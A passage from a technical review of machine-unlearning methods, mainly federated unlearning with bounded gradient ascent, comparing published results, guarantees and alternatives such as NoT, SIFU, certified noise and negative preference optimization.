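Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*, tested the method with five clients, one of which had stamped 90% of its images. In their main scenario this client left late, after 50 rounds of training on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives clean accuracy first and backdoor accuracy second:

| Dataset | Before | End of unlearning phase | End of post-training | Retrained |
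|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% / 99.4% | 39.5% / 0% | 99.0% / 11.6% | 99.1% / 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% / 98.4% | 56.7% / 0% | 80.5% / 10.0% | 79.6% / 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.1% / 94.6% | 30.5% / 0% | 43.0% / 0.4% | 42.8% / 0.9% |

These results largely agree with the original ones. The final models are close to the retrained models on both measures, and the ascent again overshot before post-training corrected it. The overshoot reduced clean accuracy by anywhere from under three percentage points on CIFAR-100 to about sixty on MNIST.

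Nguyen and colleagues also included a control that Halimi and colleagues lacked, in which the other clients kept training without the target client. Backdoor accuracy at the end was still 95.7% on MNIST, 48.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on CIFAR-100, so post-training alone doesn't explain the method's success here.

The method did worse when the client left early. On CIFAR-10, when the client left after only 20 rounds of training, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100% during post-training. The remaining clients had no stamped images, so their training could not have reintroduced the backdoor. The ascent had suppressed the backdoor but left most of what produced it in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method is effective only for late departures. For early departures, they advise retraining from scratch, or using FedEraser if there will be only one or two unlearning rounds.

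On CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues measured these times:

| Scenario | Retraining | Bounded ascent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late departure | 6,720 s | 219 s | 30.75 times |
| Early departure | 1,377 s | 207 s | 6.64 times |
| Early departure, only two unlearning rounds | 1,370 s | 24 s | 57.98 times |

The largest speed-up came in a scenario where the researchers judged the method ineffective. The times also appear to exclude post-training. Retraining took about 67 seconds per round, so 30 rounds of post-training at that pace would add about 2,000 seconds and cut the late-departure speed-up from 31 times to about three. A federation could probably stop post-training sooner, though, because clean accuracy had already reached 41.8% at the first measurement during post-training.

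In the last part of the study, the target client rejoined with its stamped images. When it rejoined, the unlearned model's backdoor accuracy was 66.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.2% on CIFAR-10, against 0% for the retrained model on both. Nguyen and colleagues count fast relearning as an advantage, because a client that rejoins wants its contribution back. For someone who wanted the data gone, it is a bad sign, because a model equivalent to the retrained one would take just as long to learn the backdoor.

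This evidence is weaker than it looks. The return cut the retrained CIFAR-100 model's clean accuracy from 42.8% to 12.3%, so its 0% may partly reflect general damage to the model. On MNIST the result was reversed, with the unlearned model at 76.2% and the retrained one at 94.2%. However, FedEraser's model also scored 0% on both CIFAR datasets, as one would expect if a method that partly retrains the model leaves less of the backdoor behind.

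### A backdoor that returns without its client

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, tested the method with ten clients and again found that the backdoor returned. They set the radius by the one-third rule but measured it from the original global model. The table shows the results when all ten clients had the same mix of classes. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

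| Dataset | Retained accuracy after ascent | Backdoor, original | Backdoor after ascent | Backdoor after post-training | Backdoor, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 89.3% | 10.1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.1% | 24.3% | 1.9% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 30.5% | 1.2% | 17.9% | 0.4% |

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, gradient ascent within the distance bound left a model about as accurate as guessing, which the bound was supposed to prevent. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the bound's fixed radius, since nobody can know the best value in advance.

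Post-training restored accuracy on the retained clients' data in all four cases, but it also restored part of the backdoor. Pan and colleagues measured the distance to the original model in three CIFAR-10 experiments and found that it shrank during post-training. They think the model was returning to the region of low loss it had come from.

Halimi and colleagues also tracked backdoor accuracy over further rounds of post-training and report no such return of the backdoor. In the late-departure tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the backdoor remained absent for 15 rounds on MNIST and for 30 on the other two datasets. Pan and colleagues ran longer tests, with up to 200 rounds of unlearning and post-training combined. The tests also differed in the networks, the learning rates and the length of the ascent.

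When clients hold different classes, average accuracy can hide large losses for some of them. In another MNIST test by Pan and colleagues, each client had only five of the ten digits. After bounded ascent, the nine retained clients had an average accuracy of 44.0%, compared with 95.9% for the retrained model. Individual clients' accuracy ranged from 0% to 99.3%. The average and spread are consistent with four clients scoring about 99% and the other five scoring almost nothing. The ascent probably left the model unable to recognise the target client's digits, even in other clients' data.

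### What the ball contributes

None of these results isolates the effect of the distance bound. Mora and colleagues list projection onto a ball and gradient clipping as common remedies for ascent's lack of an upper limit. Halimi and colleagues use both, along with an early stop, and report no run without the projection. Their success could be due to any of the three, or to the small number of steps.

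With ten clients, the distance bound could affect only a small part of the ascent. Each client holds 6,000 MNIST images, so five epochs take about 30 steps. If the radius is about 7, as estimated earlier, ascent from the reference model needs at least 22 steps to reach the edge of the ball, and the projection changes nothing until then.

Pan and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a comparison, though they don't present it as one. They tested a variant of their own method that used plain ascent on cross-entropy without a ball. This can be set beside their results for the bounded method when each client had half of the classes. Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every case. The accuracies on the retained clients' data were:

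| Dataset | Before | Ascent without the ball | Ascent with the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.9% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.8% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.7% | 1.4% | 26.5% |

The bounded method kept more accuracy than the unbounded one on the two photographic datasets, but almost no more on Fashion-MNIST. The unbounded runs had a different safeguard, a rule that kept each update perpendicular to the retained clients' gradients. That rule should have helped them, so the comparison favours the distance bound. But the size of the benefit means little because the two methods differ in so many ways.

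*FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner comparison of a different projection, one that changes the direction of each ascent step but does not limit how far the model can move. The target client uses artificial images generated from the trained model in place of the retained data. If a step would raise the loss on those images, the client removes the part of the step that does so. For example, if the step is (2, 1) and the gradient on the artificial images is (1, 0), the corrected step is (0, 1). Without this correction, retained accuracy was 77.20%, the lowest of the variants tested. This supports protecting retained knowledge during ascent, but it does not show whether an L2 ball is a good way to do it.

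To measure the effect of the distance bound, a researcher would have to run the same ascent with and without it and record how often the projection moved the model.

### Breaking a layer and repairing it

Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues take the opposite approach in *NoT* and deliberately damage the model. They reverse the signs of the first layer's weights, which makes the model's answers useless because the later layers have adapted to that layer's normal outputs. The remaining clients then repair the model by training it further.

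The reasoning is that a model that already fits its data well has little reason to change, so ordinary further training forgets slowly. Let G be the difference between the model's losses on the forget set and the retain set. Suppose that G can change by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights travel, and that training lowers the loss on the retain set by D. For gradient descent with very small steps and no randomness, the training time t must satisfy

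t ≥ (change in G)² / (K² D)

The weights move at a speed equal to the gradient's length, and the loss falls at the square of that speed. To travel a distance s in time t, the model must therefore lower its loss by at least s²/t. If G has to change by 1 and K is 1, a model with 0.01 of loss to remove needs a time of at least 100, while a broken model with 2 to remove needs at least 0.5. These are minimum times, so a high loss makes quick forgetting possible but doesn't ensure it.

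The first layer of Halimi and colleagues' digit classifier has 832 weights. Reversing their signs moves the model by twice the length of the layer's weight vector, or about 6.7 if the weights have their typical starting size. That is close to the ball's estimated radius of 7. The reversal changes each of the 832 weights by about 0.2 and leaves the rest alone, whereas a move of the same length spread evenly over the whole network would change each weight by about 0.005.

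Khalil and colleagues compared NoT with bounded ascent on images with no planted pattern. One of ten clients left, and each method included further training by the other nine. The table gives the final accuracy on the departed client's data, which should match the retrained model's. ResNet-18 is a mid-sized image network, and ViT is a larger one that uses attention.

| Dataset and network | Retrained | Further training only | Bounded ascent | NoT |
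|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 83.1% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 53.3% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 48.3% | 94.2% | 61.4% | 50.8% |

In the first three rows, bounded ascent caused hardly more forgetting than further training alone. It caused much more in the last two, but on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, accuracy on the retained data was only 73.3%, against 99.7% after retraining. A competitor ran these tests, and a better choice of radius might have improved the results. Still, the tests resemble an ordinary withdrawal of data more closely than any backdoor test does, and their results are the least encouraging for the method.

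NoT was closer to the retrained model in every row, although a third method, FCU, beat it in both ResNet-18 tests. With the small network, repairing the model after negation took NoT about half as much communication as retraining on CIFAR-10, but 96% as much on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues also say that negation severely disrupts what the model has learned and requires extensive further training.

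Changing a layer's weights by a large amount is not enough to make a model forget. When Khalil and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones instead of negating them, the model after further training was about as far from the retrained model as if they had left the layer unchanged.

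## What a bound on distance guarantees and what it does not

No experiment has isolated how much the distance bound contributed to the 2022 method's results, but it can be shown with calculus that the bound limits how much the loss on the retain set can rise. The limit depends on the curvature of that loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights move.

### The limit on harm

Let F_r be the average loss on the retain set, and suppose its curvature is at most L in every direction, everywhere in the ball. Start at the centre and move in a straight line towards any other model. At first the loss can rise no faster than ‖g‖ per unit of distance, where g is the gradient of F_r at the centre. Each further unit of distance adds at most L to that slope, so after a distance s it is at most ‖g‖ + Ls. Adding up the slopes from 0 to δ gives

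F_r(w) − F_r(w_ref) ≤ ‖g‖ δ + ½ L δ²

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) use the same inequality in *Descent-to-Delete* to bound the extra loss in terms of distance from the best model.

If training has brought the retained gradient to zero, only the last term remains. With L = 100, the loss can rise by at most 0.5 for δ = 0.1 and by at most 50 for δ = 1. A ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a loss of 2.30, so a limit of 50 does not rule out complete collapse. With the digit classifier's radius of about 7, the last term is 24.5 L. The curvature would have to stay below about 0.004 throughout the ball to guarantee a rise of no more than 0.1. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 remains stable at curvatures up to 200, so successful training is not evidence that the loss is this flat.

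The limit allows for the worst direction, so the retained loss may rise by less when ascent moves in another direction. In the ten-point example, with the ball centred on 0.9 and a radius of 2, the retained gradient is 0.9 and the curvature is 1, so the limit is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8. The loss on the nine retained points would rise by that much at 2.9, the upper edge of the ball, but ascent goes to the lower edge, −1.1, where it rises by only 0.2.

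For a deep network, nobody knows the value of L over a whole ball, and the curvature at the centre isn't enough to determine it. ReLU networks strictly have no such L, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. A weaker limit still applies, equal to δ times the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, but that slope is just as hard to find.

### Steep and flat directions

A ball allows the same distance in every direction, whatever the curvature. Suppose the retained loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, with no gradient at the centre:

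| Distance moved | Rise along the steep direction | Rise along the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

A developer who tolerates a rise of 0.5 in the retain-set loss could allow a move of 0.1 in the steep direction and 10 in the flat one, but no single radius sets both limits. If removing a client's influence takes a move of 5 along the flat direction, it raises the loss by just 0.125. A radius of 0.1 is too small for that move, while a radius of 5 also leaves room for a move along the steep direction that raises the loss by 1,250.

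An ellipsoid that is narrow in steep directions and long in flat ones would fit better. The Newton step that Jin and colleagues use adjusts similarly, by dividing the gradient in each direction by the curvature there. A gradient of 0.05 leads to a move of 0.0005 in the steep direction and 5 in the flat one. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also uses second derivatives, to find the weights most sensitive to the forgotten data and reset only those. The departing client in the 2022 method can't compute the ellipsoid alone, because it would need the curvature of the other clients' losses.

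### The radius decides where ascent ends

If the loss on the forget set is convex, it reaches its maximum over a ball at a point on the surface. Any line through a model inside the ball meets the surface on both sides of that model. By convexity, the loss at the model is at most a weighted average of the losses at those two surface points, so at least one of them has a loss as high or higher.

On a convex loss, full-gradient ascent also eventually reaches the surface of the ball, provided the first gradient isn't zero. The gradient never shrinks from one step to the next, so every step inside the ball raises the loss by at least a fixed amount. This can't continue indefinitely because the loss within the ball is bounded.

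Part of this argument extends to deep networks that end in a linear layer. With the earlier layers fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the last layer's weights, so changing those weights alone can move any model inside the ball to the surface without lowering the loss. The highest loss in the ball is therefore again at distance δ from the centre. Unless something like the threshold τ stops the ascent first, the developer's choice of radius largely determines how far the model moves.

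The ten-point example shows the consequence. Put the ball around the original weight, 1. Ascent on the point at 10 pushes the weight down to 1 − δ and holds it there:

| Radius | Final weight | Average loss on the nine retained points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

The result matches the retrained model only when the radius δ is 1, the distance between the original and retrained models. With a radius above 2, the result fits the nine retained points worse than the original model did. The correct radius also changes with the data. If the removed point had been at 30, the original weight and the correct radius would both have been 3.

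### A radius that ignores the client

Halimi and colleagues' one-third rule bases the radius on the distance to random models and doesn't account for how much the departing client changed the model, so a client that contributed one unusual record gets nearly the same radius as one that contributed half the data.

The network's design, however, has a large effect on the radius. Even with the same client data, doubling the digit classifier's main hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 units would increase the distance between two freshly initialised networks by about 35%, and the radius would grow roughly in proportion.

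For some convex problems, it is possible to limit a record's influence directly. Suppose the loss on every record has a curvature of at least m and a gradient no longer than G. Neel and colleagues prove that adding or deleting one of n records moves the best model by at most

2G / (mn)

With G = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the formula gives a limit of 0.002 for deleting one record. Applying it repeatedly gives a limit of about 4.5 for deleting 2,000 records. A radius based on this formula would at least grow with the size of the forget set.

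The radius given by the formula could still be much too large. In the ten-point example, m is 1 and the gradients are at most 10 for weights between 0 and 10, so the formula gives 2, but the true shift is 1. Ascent in a ball of radius 2 would end at −1, where the retained loss is the same as before unlearning. An upper limit on a record's influence is a poor choice of radius because ascent goes all the way to the edge of the ball.

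A distance bound also cannot correct an update in the wrong direction, whatever its radius. In the logistic model of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, ascent and retraining can move a weight to opposite sides of its original value. The best radius for such a weight is zero, because any larger radius lets ascent move it further from its retrained value and only limits how far.

### Closeness to the retrained model

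If the original and retrained models are a distance D apart, a model within δ of the original can be up to D + δ from the retrained one. Staying near the original is therefore good evidence of successful unlearning only when D is small, and in that case there was little to unlearn.

*Position* (2026) defines approximate unlearning by distance from the retrained model, in either weights or behaviour. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the same principle to accuracy. It measures how far a model's accuracy is from the retrained model's on the forget set and on the retain set, then adds the two gaps, so a lower score is better. Suppose the retrained model has 80% accuracy on the forget set and 90% on the retain set. An original model with 99% and 92% scores 21 points, while a model that ascent has pushed down to 0% and 88% scores 82. By this measure, leaving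 the original model unchanged would have been better than applying ascent.

### A certificate from closeness and noise

Neel and colleagues show how closeness to the retrained model can support a formal guarantee. For every set S of possible models, they require

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε P(retrained model in S) + κ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Here ε limits how much likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than the other, and κ is a small allowance for exceptions. (The literature usually writes δ for κ.) With both near zero, an observer who sees the published model can hardly tell whether the developer retrained it or unlearned the data.

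Closeness alone doesn't achieve this. If two procedures always produce the same two models, an observer who knows both can tell them apart however near they are. Neel and colleagues therefore add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight before publishing either model. If the models were at most Δ apart before the noise, the condition holds with

ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) √(2 ln(1/κ))

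For ε = 1 and κ = 0.00001, σ has to be about 4.9 times Δ.

They make Δ small by ordinary descent on the retained data. After a deletion, the developer starts from the previous model, which can't be far from the new optimum because one record has limited influence. If the curvature is between m and M, each descent step multiplies the remaining distance by at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m). After I steps the unlearned model is close to the retained optimum. So is a model trained from scratch for long enough, and the two are at most

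Δ = (8G/mn) · γ^I / (1 − γ^I)

apart. This assumes that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size n.

The table uses G = 1, m = 0.1, M = 0.9 and n = 10,000, with the same ε and κ as before. The last two columns apply the smoothness inequality to the noise, and give the approximate limit on the average rise in loss:

| Descent steps | Largest gap Δ | Noise σ per weight | Rise with 1,000 weights | Rise with 1,000,000 weights |
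|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00096 | 0.0047 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.000093 | 0.00046 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |

Ten more steps cut the noise about tenfold. The harm from the noise grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is a serious obstacle for large networks. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that more noise makes a model more independent of its training data but can also degrade its performance.

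This method uses gradient descent to bring the model close to the optimum, rather than gradient ascent on the deleted record's loss. Its projection step only keeps the model within a fixed region of permitted models that contains the optimum. The guarantee covers only the published model, not the noiseless copy that the developer keeps as the starting point for the next deletion. A slower version of the method doesn't need this copy.

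In principle, the 2022 ball could also give a value for Δ. Two models in the same ball are at most 2δ apart, so a developer could project both the unlearned and the retrained model into it and add noise to match. With a radius of 7 and the same ε and κ, σ would be about 69 per weight. Starting weights in the digit classifier's largest layer are typically around 0.01, so this noise would make the model useless. The centre of the ball would also have to be independent of the forget set, but the departing client still influences the 2022 reference model. Jin and colleagues accordingly list the method as uncertified.

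The proof in *Descent-to-Delete* requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum. For convex losses without one, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which reduces the noise required but makes the model fit the data less well. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) makes no assumptions about the loss. It adds noise while fine-tuning the model on the retain set, so it can certify unlearning for deep networks.

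### Adding up a client's contributions

*SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2024) applies distance and noise to federated averaging. In every round, the server calculates how much leaving a given client out of the average would change the new global model. This change equals the distance between the global model and the 2022 method's reference model. In the earlier five-client example, the values were 0.30 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.05.

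The 2022 method subtracts only the last round's contribution, but SIFU counts every round. Later training can shrink or magnify an early difference, so SIFU multiplies each contribution by a factor B for every local step taken since, and adds up the results:

Ψ(n) = d₀B^((n−1)K) + d₁B^((n−2)K) + … + d_{n−1}

Here d_s is the client's contribution in round s, and K is the number of local steps per round. Fraboni and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses, Ψ(n) is at least the distance between the global model after n rounds and the model that n rounds without the client would have produced. B is below 1 when the clients' losses are strongly convex, equal to 1 when they are merely convex and above 1 when they are not convex. A client that contributes 0.05 in every round, with K = 10, gives these limits:

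| Loss | B | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Convex | 1 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Not convex | 1.01 | 0.81 | about 10,000 |

When the client leaves, the server returns to the latest global model for which Ψ is below a threshold, adds noise to it, and resumes training with the remaining clients. For ε near 1 and κ = 0.00001, the threshold is about a fifth of σ. Even with σ = 1, a hundred times the typical starting weight, the server in the convex example could keep only four rounds of training.

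SIFU therefore has a certificate for non-convex losses too, but it may require the federation to repeat most of its training. The server has to store one earlier global model for each client that might leave, but not the full history of updates. Unlike the 2022 method, SIFU doesn't need the departing client's help or data after the request.

### Weight distance as a measure of unlearning

Halimi and colleagues describe their ball as consistent with an argument by Thudi, Deza and colleagues in *Unrolling SGD* (2021). *Unrolling SGD* recommends judging approximate unlearning by verification error, the L2 distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one. This supports L2 distance as a measure, but not centring a ball on a model that still contains the forget set's influence.

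Verification error is useful because it limits other differences between the unlearned and retrained models. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so as the distance shrinks to zero, the unlearned model's outputs on any fixed dataset converge to the retrained model's. If the outputs near the retrained model change by at most 3 for each unit of distance, a distance of 0.01 limits the difference in outputs to 0.03. Thudi and colleagues also prove that a small average distance limits the difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights. The proof assumes, among other things, batches of one example and an unlearning update that depends only on the starting weights and the order of the data.

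A large distance between two models' weights proves much less than a small one, because the models can still produce the same outputs. For example, a network might have two hidden units with the same activation function, incoming weights 1 and 3, and outgoing weights 2 and 5. Swapping the units changes the weights from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (3, 1, 5, 2), a distance of about 5.1, but leaves every output the same.

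Thudi and colleagues acknowledge this and two other drawbacks. Measuring the distance requires a retrained model, which a developer could use instead of the unlearned one. Rounding errors alone can also make two training runs end at different weights, even with the same start and data order. They also compared verification error with a membership inference score, using 27 sets of models with different training settings. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a model closer to the retrained one was not reliably safer from membership inference.

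To avoid retraining, they estimate the error from the path of training. They approximate the final weights as

w_t ≈ w₀ − η [∇F₀(w₀) + ∇F₁(w₀) + … + ∇F_{t−1}(w₀)] + corrections

All the gradients in the brackets use the starting weights w₀, so a developer can add back the removed batch's gradient without disturbing the others. This is an ascent step, but with the gradient from the start of training instead of the end. It leaves the corrections in place, and Thudi and colleagues estimate their size as

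½ η² h (t − 1) ‖w_t − w₀‖₂

where h is the average over the training steps of the largest curvature. The estimate grows with the distance that training moved the model.

They therefore added a penalty during training that kept the final weights closer to the starting ones. On DistilBERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews, this reduced the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92.1%. A stronger penalty reduced the error to 0.43 but lowered accuracy to 87.2%. In these tests, staying close to the starting model helped unlearning. But that model came from before the training run that used the batch to be removed, and the developer had to limit the distance during training.

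Researchers still compare weights. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning in image models, measures the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' weights in each layer. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compares histograms of the two models' weights, but warns that similar histograms don't establish that the models work alike. For example, randomly shuffling all of a network's weights would ruin the network without changing its histogram.

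### Why final weights cannot prove unlearning

Later in 2021, Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a perfect match in weights can't prove unlearning, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

In a mean-fitting model like the one in the ten-point example, a training step on a batch with points at 0 and 10 uses the average gradient, w − 5. A batch with points at 4 and 6 has the same average gradient at every w. A developer asked to remove the point at 10 could therefore leave the model unchanged, replace the first batch with the second in the training log, and present the log as evidence of retraining without that point. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

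In real data the match is only approximate, but larger batches make it easier. If s² is the total variance of the update from a single example, the update from a batch of b examples differs from the average update by r or more with probability at most

s² / (b r²)

With s² = 1 and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.5 for batches of 200 and 0.01 for batches of 10,000. In large batches, almost any selection of examples produces nearly the same step.

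Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small digit classifier trained on MNIST. For a step that used the image to be removed, they drew many random batches without it and chose the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the original weights by an L2 distance of about 0.000001. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance was still below 0.0001. An auditor has to tolerate some distance because different hardware gives slightly different results for the same computation.

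Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that no one can verify it from the outcome. This is convincing as a claim about proof, since a departing hospital can't establish from the final weights, or from their distance to any other model, that the federation removed its data. It is less convincing as an objection to every definition based on retrained models. Forging shows that some choice of batches could have led to these weights without the record. Honest retraining chooses batches at random and might almost never make that choice, so forging and honest retraining can still be distinguished under a definition that compares whole distributions of models. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but they want an auditor to check that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

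Whether forging works also depends on the data. It would fail in the original ten-point example, because the other nine points are all at 0 and no batch of them averages 5. An unusual record, whose removal may matter most to its owner, is likely to be the hardest to replace. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports that Baluta and colleagues found exact forging unrealistic under a fixed-point model of computation, and that Suliman and colleagues argued that forging is difficult and detectable. It also proves that data capable of forging a given gradient becomes rapidly scarcer as the permitted error shrinks. Scarcity among all possible data is only partly reassuring, because a dishonest developer would search for suitable batches.

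Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation as a remedy. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for this, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against forged batches. If the departing client in the 2022 method supplied such a proof, the other clients would know that it had performed the ascent and the projection as agreed, but they would still need separate evidence that those steps remove the data's influence.

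## Ways to limit ascent other than a distance bound

A distance bound keeps the weights near a trusted model but doesn't account for how ascent changes the model's answers. Other researchers have changed the loss, capped individual weights or adjusted the direction of each step to avoid harm, and one recent proposal doesn't use ascent at all. Nearly all of these methods need something that the departing client doesn't need in the 2022 method, usually retained data or help from the clients who hold it.

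### Losses whose pull fades

Negative preference optimization comes from a way of training language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In unlearning there are only answers to reject, so Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred ones. If the original model gave an answer the probability p₀ and the current model gives it p, the loss is

loss = (2/β) ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The developer lowers this loss by ordinary descent. It starts at (2/β) ln 2 and can't fall below zero. The gradient is the one that plain ascent would use, multiplied by a weight for each answer:

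weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight is 1 at the start and fades as the answer becomes less likely:

| p relative to p₀ | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because in a language model p is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if the probability of each token falls to just under a third of its earlier value. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and the method gets closer to plain ascent.

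The fading weight slows the divergence from linear to logarithmic. In the two-answer model used earlier, with the same learning rate and β = 1, the correct answer's lead falls from 2 to about −7.7 in 1,000 steps and −10.0 in 10,000. Under plain ascent, it falls to about −990 and −9,990. Once p is small, the size of each step is roughly proportional to p, so taking ten times as many steps lowers the lead by only a further ln 10, or 2.3. With β = 0.1, the further drop is about 23.

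For n forgotten examples in logistic regression, with nearly perpendicular inputs as before and a learning rate of at most 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that

C₁√n ln(1 + C₂ηt/n) ≤ ‖X(w_t − w₀)‖₂ ≤ C₁√n ln(1 + C₃ηt/n)

The model therefore never converges under this loss either, but the developer has far more time to stop training. The loss doesn't indicate where to stop, because its weight depends on how the current model compares with the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the retrained model would give it 0.5. With β = 1, the weight is still 0.71 when the current model's probability reaches 0.5, so further training keeps lowering it.

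The 2024 results on TOFU were a large advance. With 5% of the authors removed, only variants of negative preference optimization reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only the variant that added descent on the retain set did so while largely preserving the model's usefulness. That variant also passed 0.05 at 20% and 30%, but at 50% and 90% it passed only after Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss to 5 and 12 respectively. The retained data protected usefulness, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 in the 10% test also improved forget quality, perhaps because the data preserved the general form of an answer while the other term removed the facts.

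Later comparisons are less favourable to negative preference optimization. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, scored Llama-2-7B on TOFU after the last epoch of unlearning, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used the epoch with the best forget quality. Negative preference optimization scored 0.007 and plain ascent 0.014. In the figures that Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5, with 10% of the authors removed and no retain loss, forget quality was 0.00003 and utility fell from 0.52 to 0.37.

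The same paper reports results on MUSE, a benchmark that includes a test of whether a model has forgotten a set of news articles. Without retained data, negative preference optimization cut the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 0, as plain ascent did. With retained data, it kept that score at 40.5, but the score for forgotten knowledge fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. The retrained model scored 33.1. Slower divergence postpones a collapse, but the weight depends only on the forget set, so it doesn't measure damage on other data.

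Pan and colleagues use a simpler loss in FedOSD, their method for federated learning:

loss = −ln(1 − p/2)

It falls from 0.69 to zero as p falls from 1 to zero. The table shows how strongly each method pushes down the correct answer's score, for an example that starts at 0.999:

| Current p | Plain ascent | Negative preference optimization, β = 1 | −ln(1 − p/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
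| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

All three start equally slowly. Halving p inside the logarithm keeps the new loss's push small at the start. Without the halving, the push would equal p and start at 0.999, and Pan and colleagues wanted to prevent the target client's gradient from overwhelming the others.

They say ascent fails because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target token's probability p has size 1/p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. But the gradient with respect to the token's logit has size 1 − p, which stays near 1 when p is small. Their loss helps because its gradient with respect to the logit shrinks as p approaches zero.

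Pan and colleagues also object to the distance bound because the developer must tune δ and no fixed δ guarantees convergence. The second objection is too strong, since full-gradient ascent on a convex loss does settle at the surface of a ball. Their own loss has no radius to choose, but it reaches its minimum only at p = 0, which is normally lower than a retrained model's p. The developer must still choose a learning rate and a number of rounds.

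The inverted hinge loss, which Cha and colleagues proposed in 2025, also replaces cross-entropy on the forget set with a bounded objective. It worked well on GPT-Neo-1.3B, where it reduced the measure of extractable text from 67.6 to 0.7 and raised the dialogue score. On Phi-1.5, in the comparison by Garg and colleagues, it preserved a utility of 0.51, but its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁷, no better than the original model's. A bounded loss can thus preserve utility by hardly changing what the model knows about the forget set, so a good utility score alone isn't evidence that unlearning worked.

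In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mix each forgotten example with K − 1 substitutes, either similar harmless examples or replies such as "I don't know." The smoothing rate r sets how the weight is divided among them. With K = 4 and r = −4, the forgotten example gets a weight of −4 and each of the three substitutes gets +1. A negative weight means ascent. At r = 0 the method is plain ascent.

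Although Pang and colleagues present smoothing as a cure for divergence, it doesn't limit the loss, and a negative smoothing rate r makes the ascent stronger. Negative rates still gave the best results on two of their three models. With 1% of the TOFU authors removed, forget quality rose from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5. No smoothing rate they tried improved it on Llama-2-7B. Plain ascent had not collapsed in these tests, so they don't show whether smoothing prevents a collapse.

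### Capping the change in each weight

Garg and colleagues keep cross-entropy and limit the weights. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to a frozen weight matrix W₀. Their version passes that product through a bounded function φ first:

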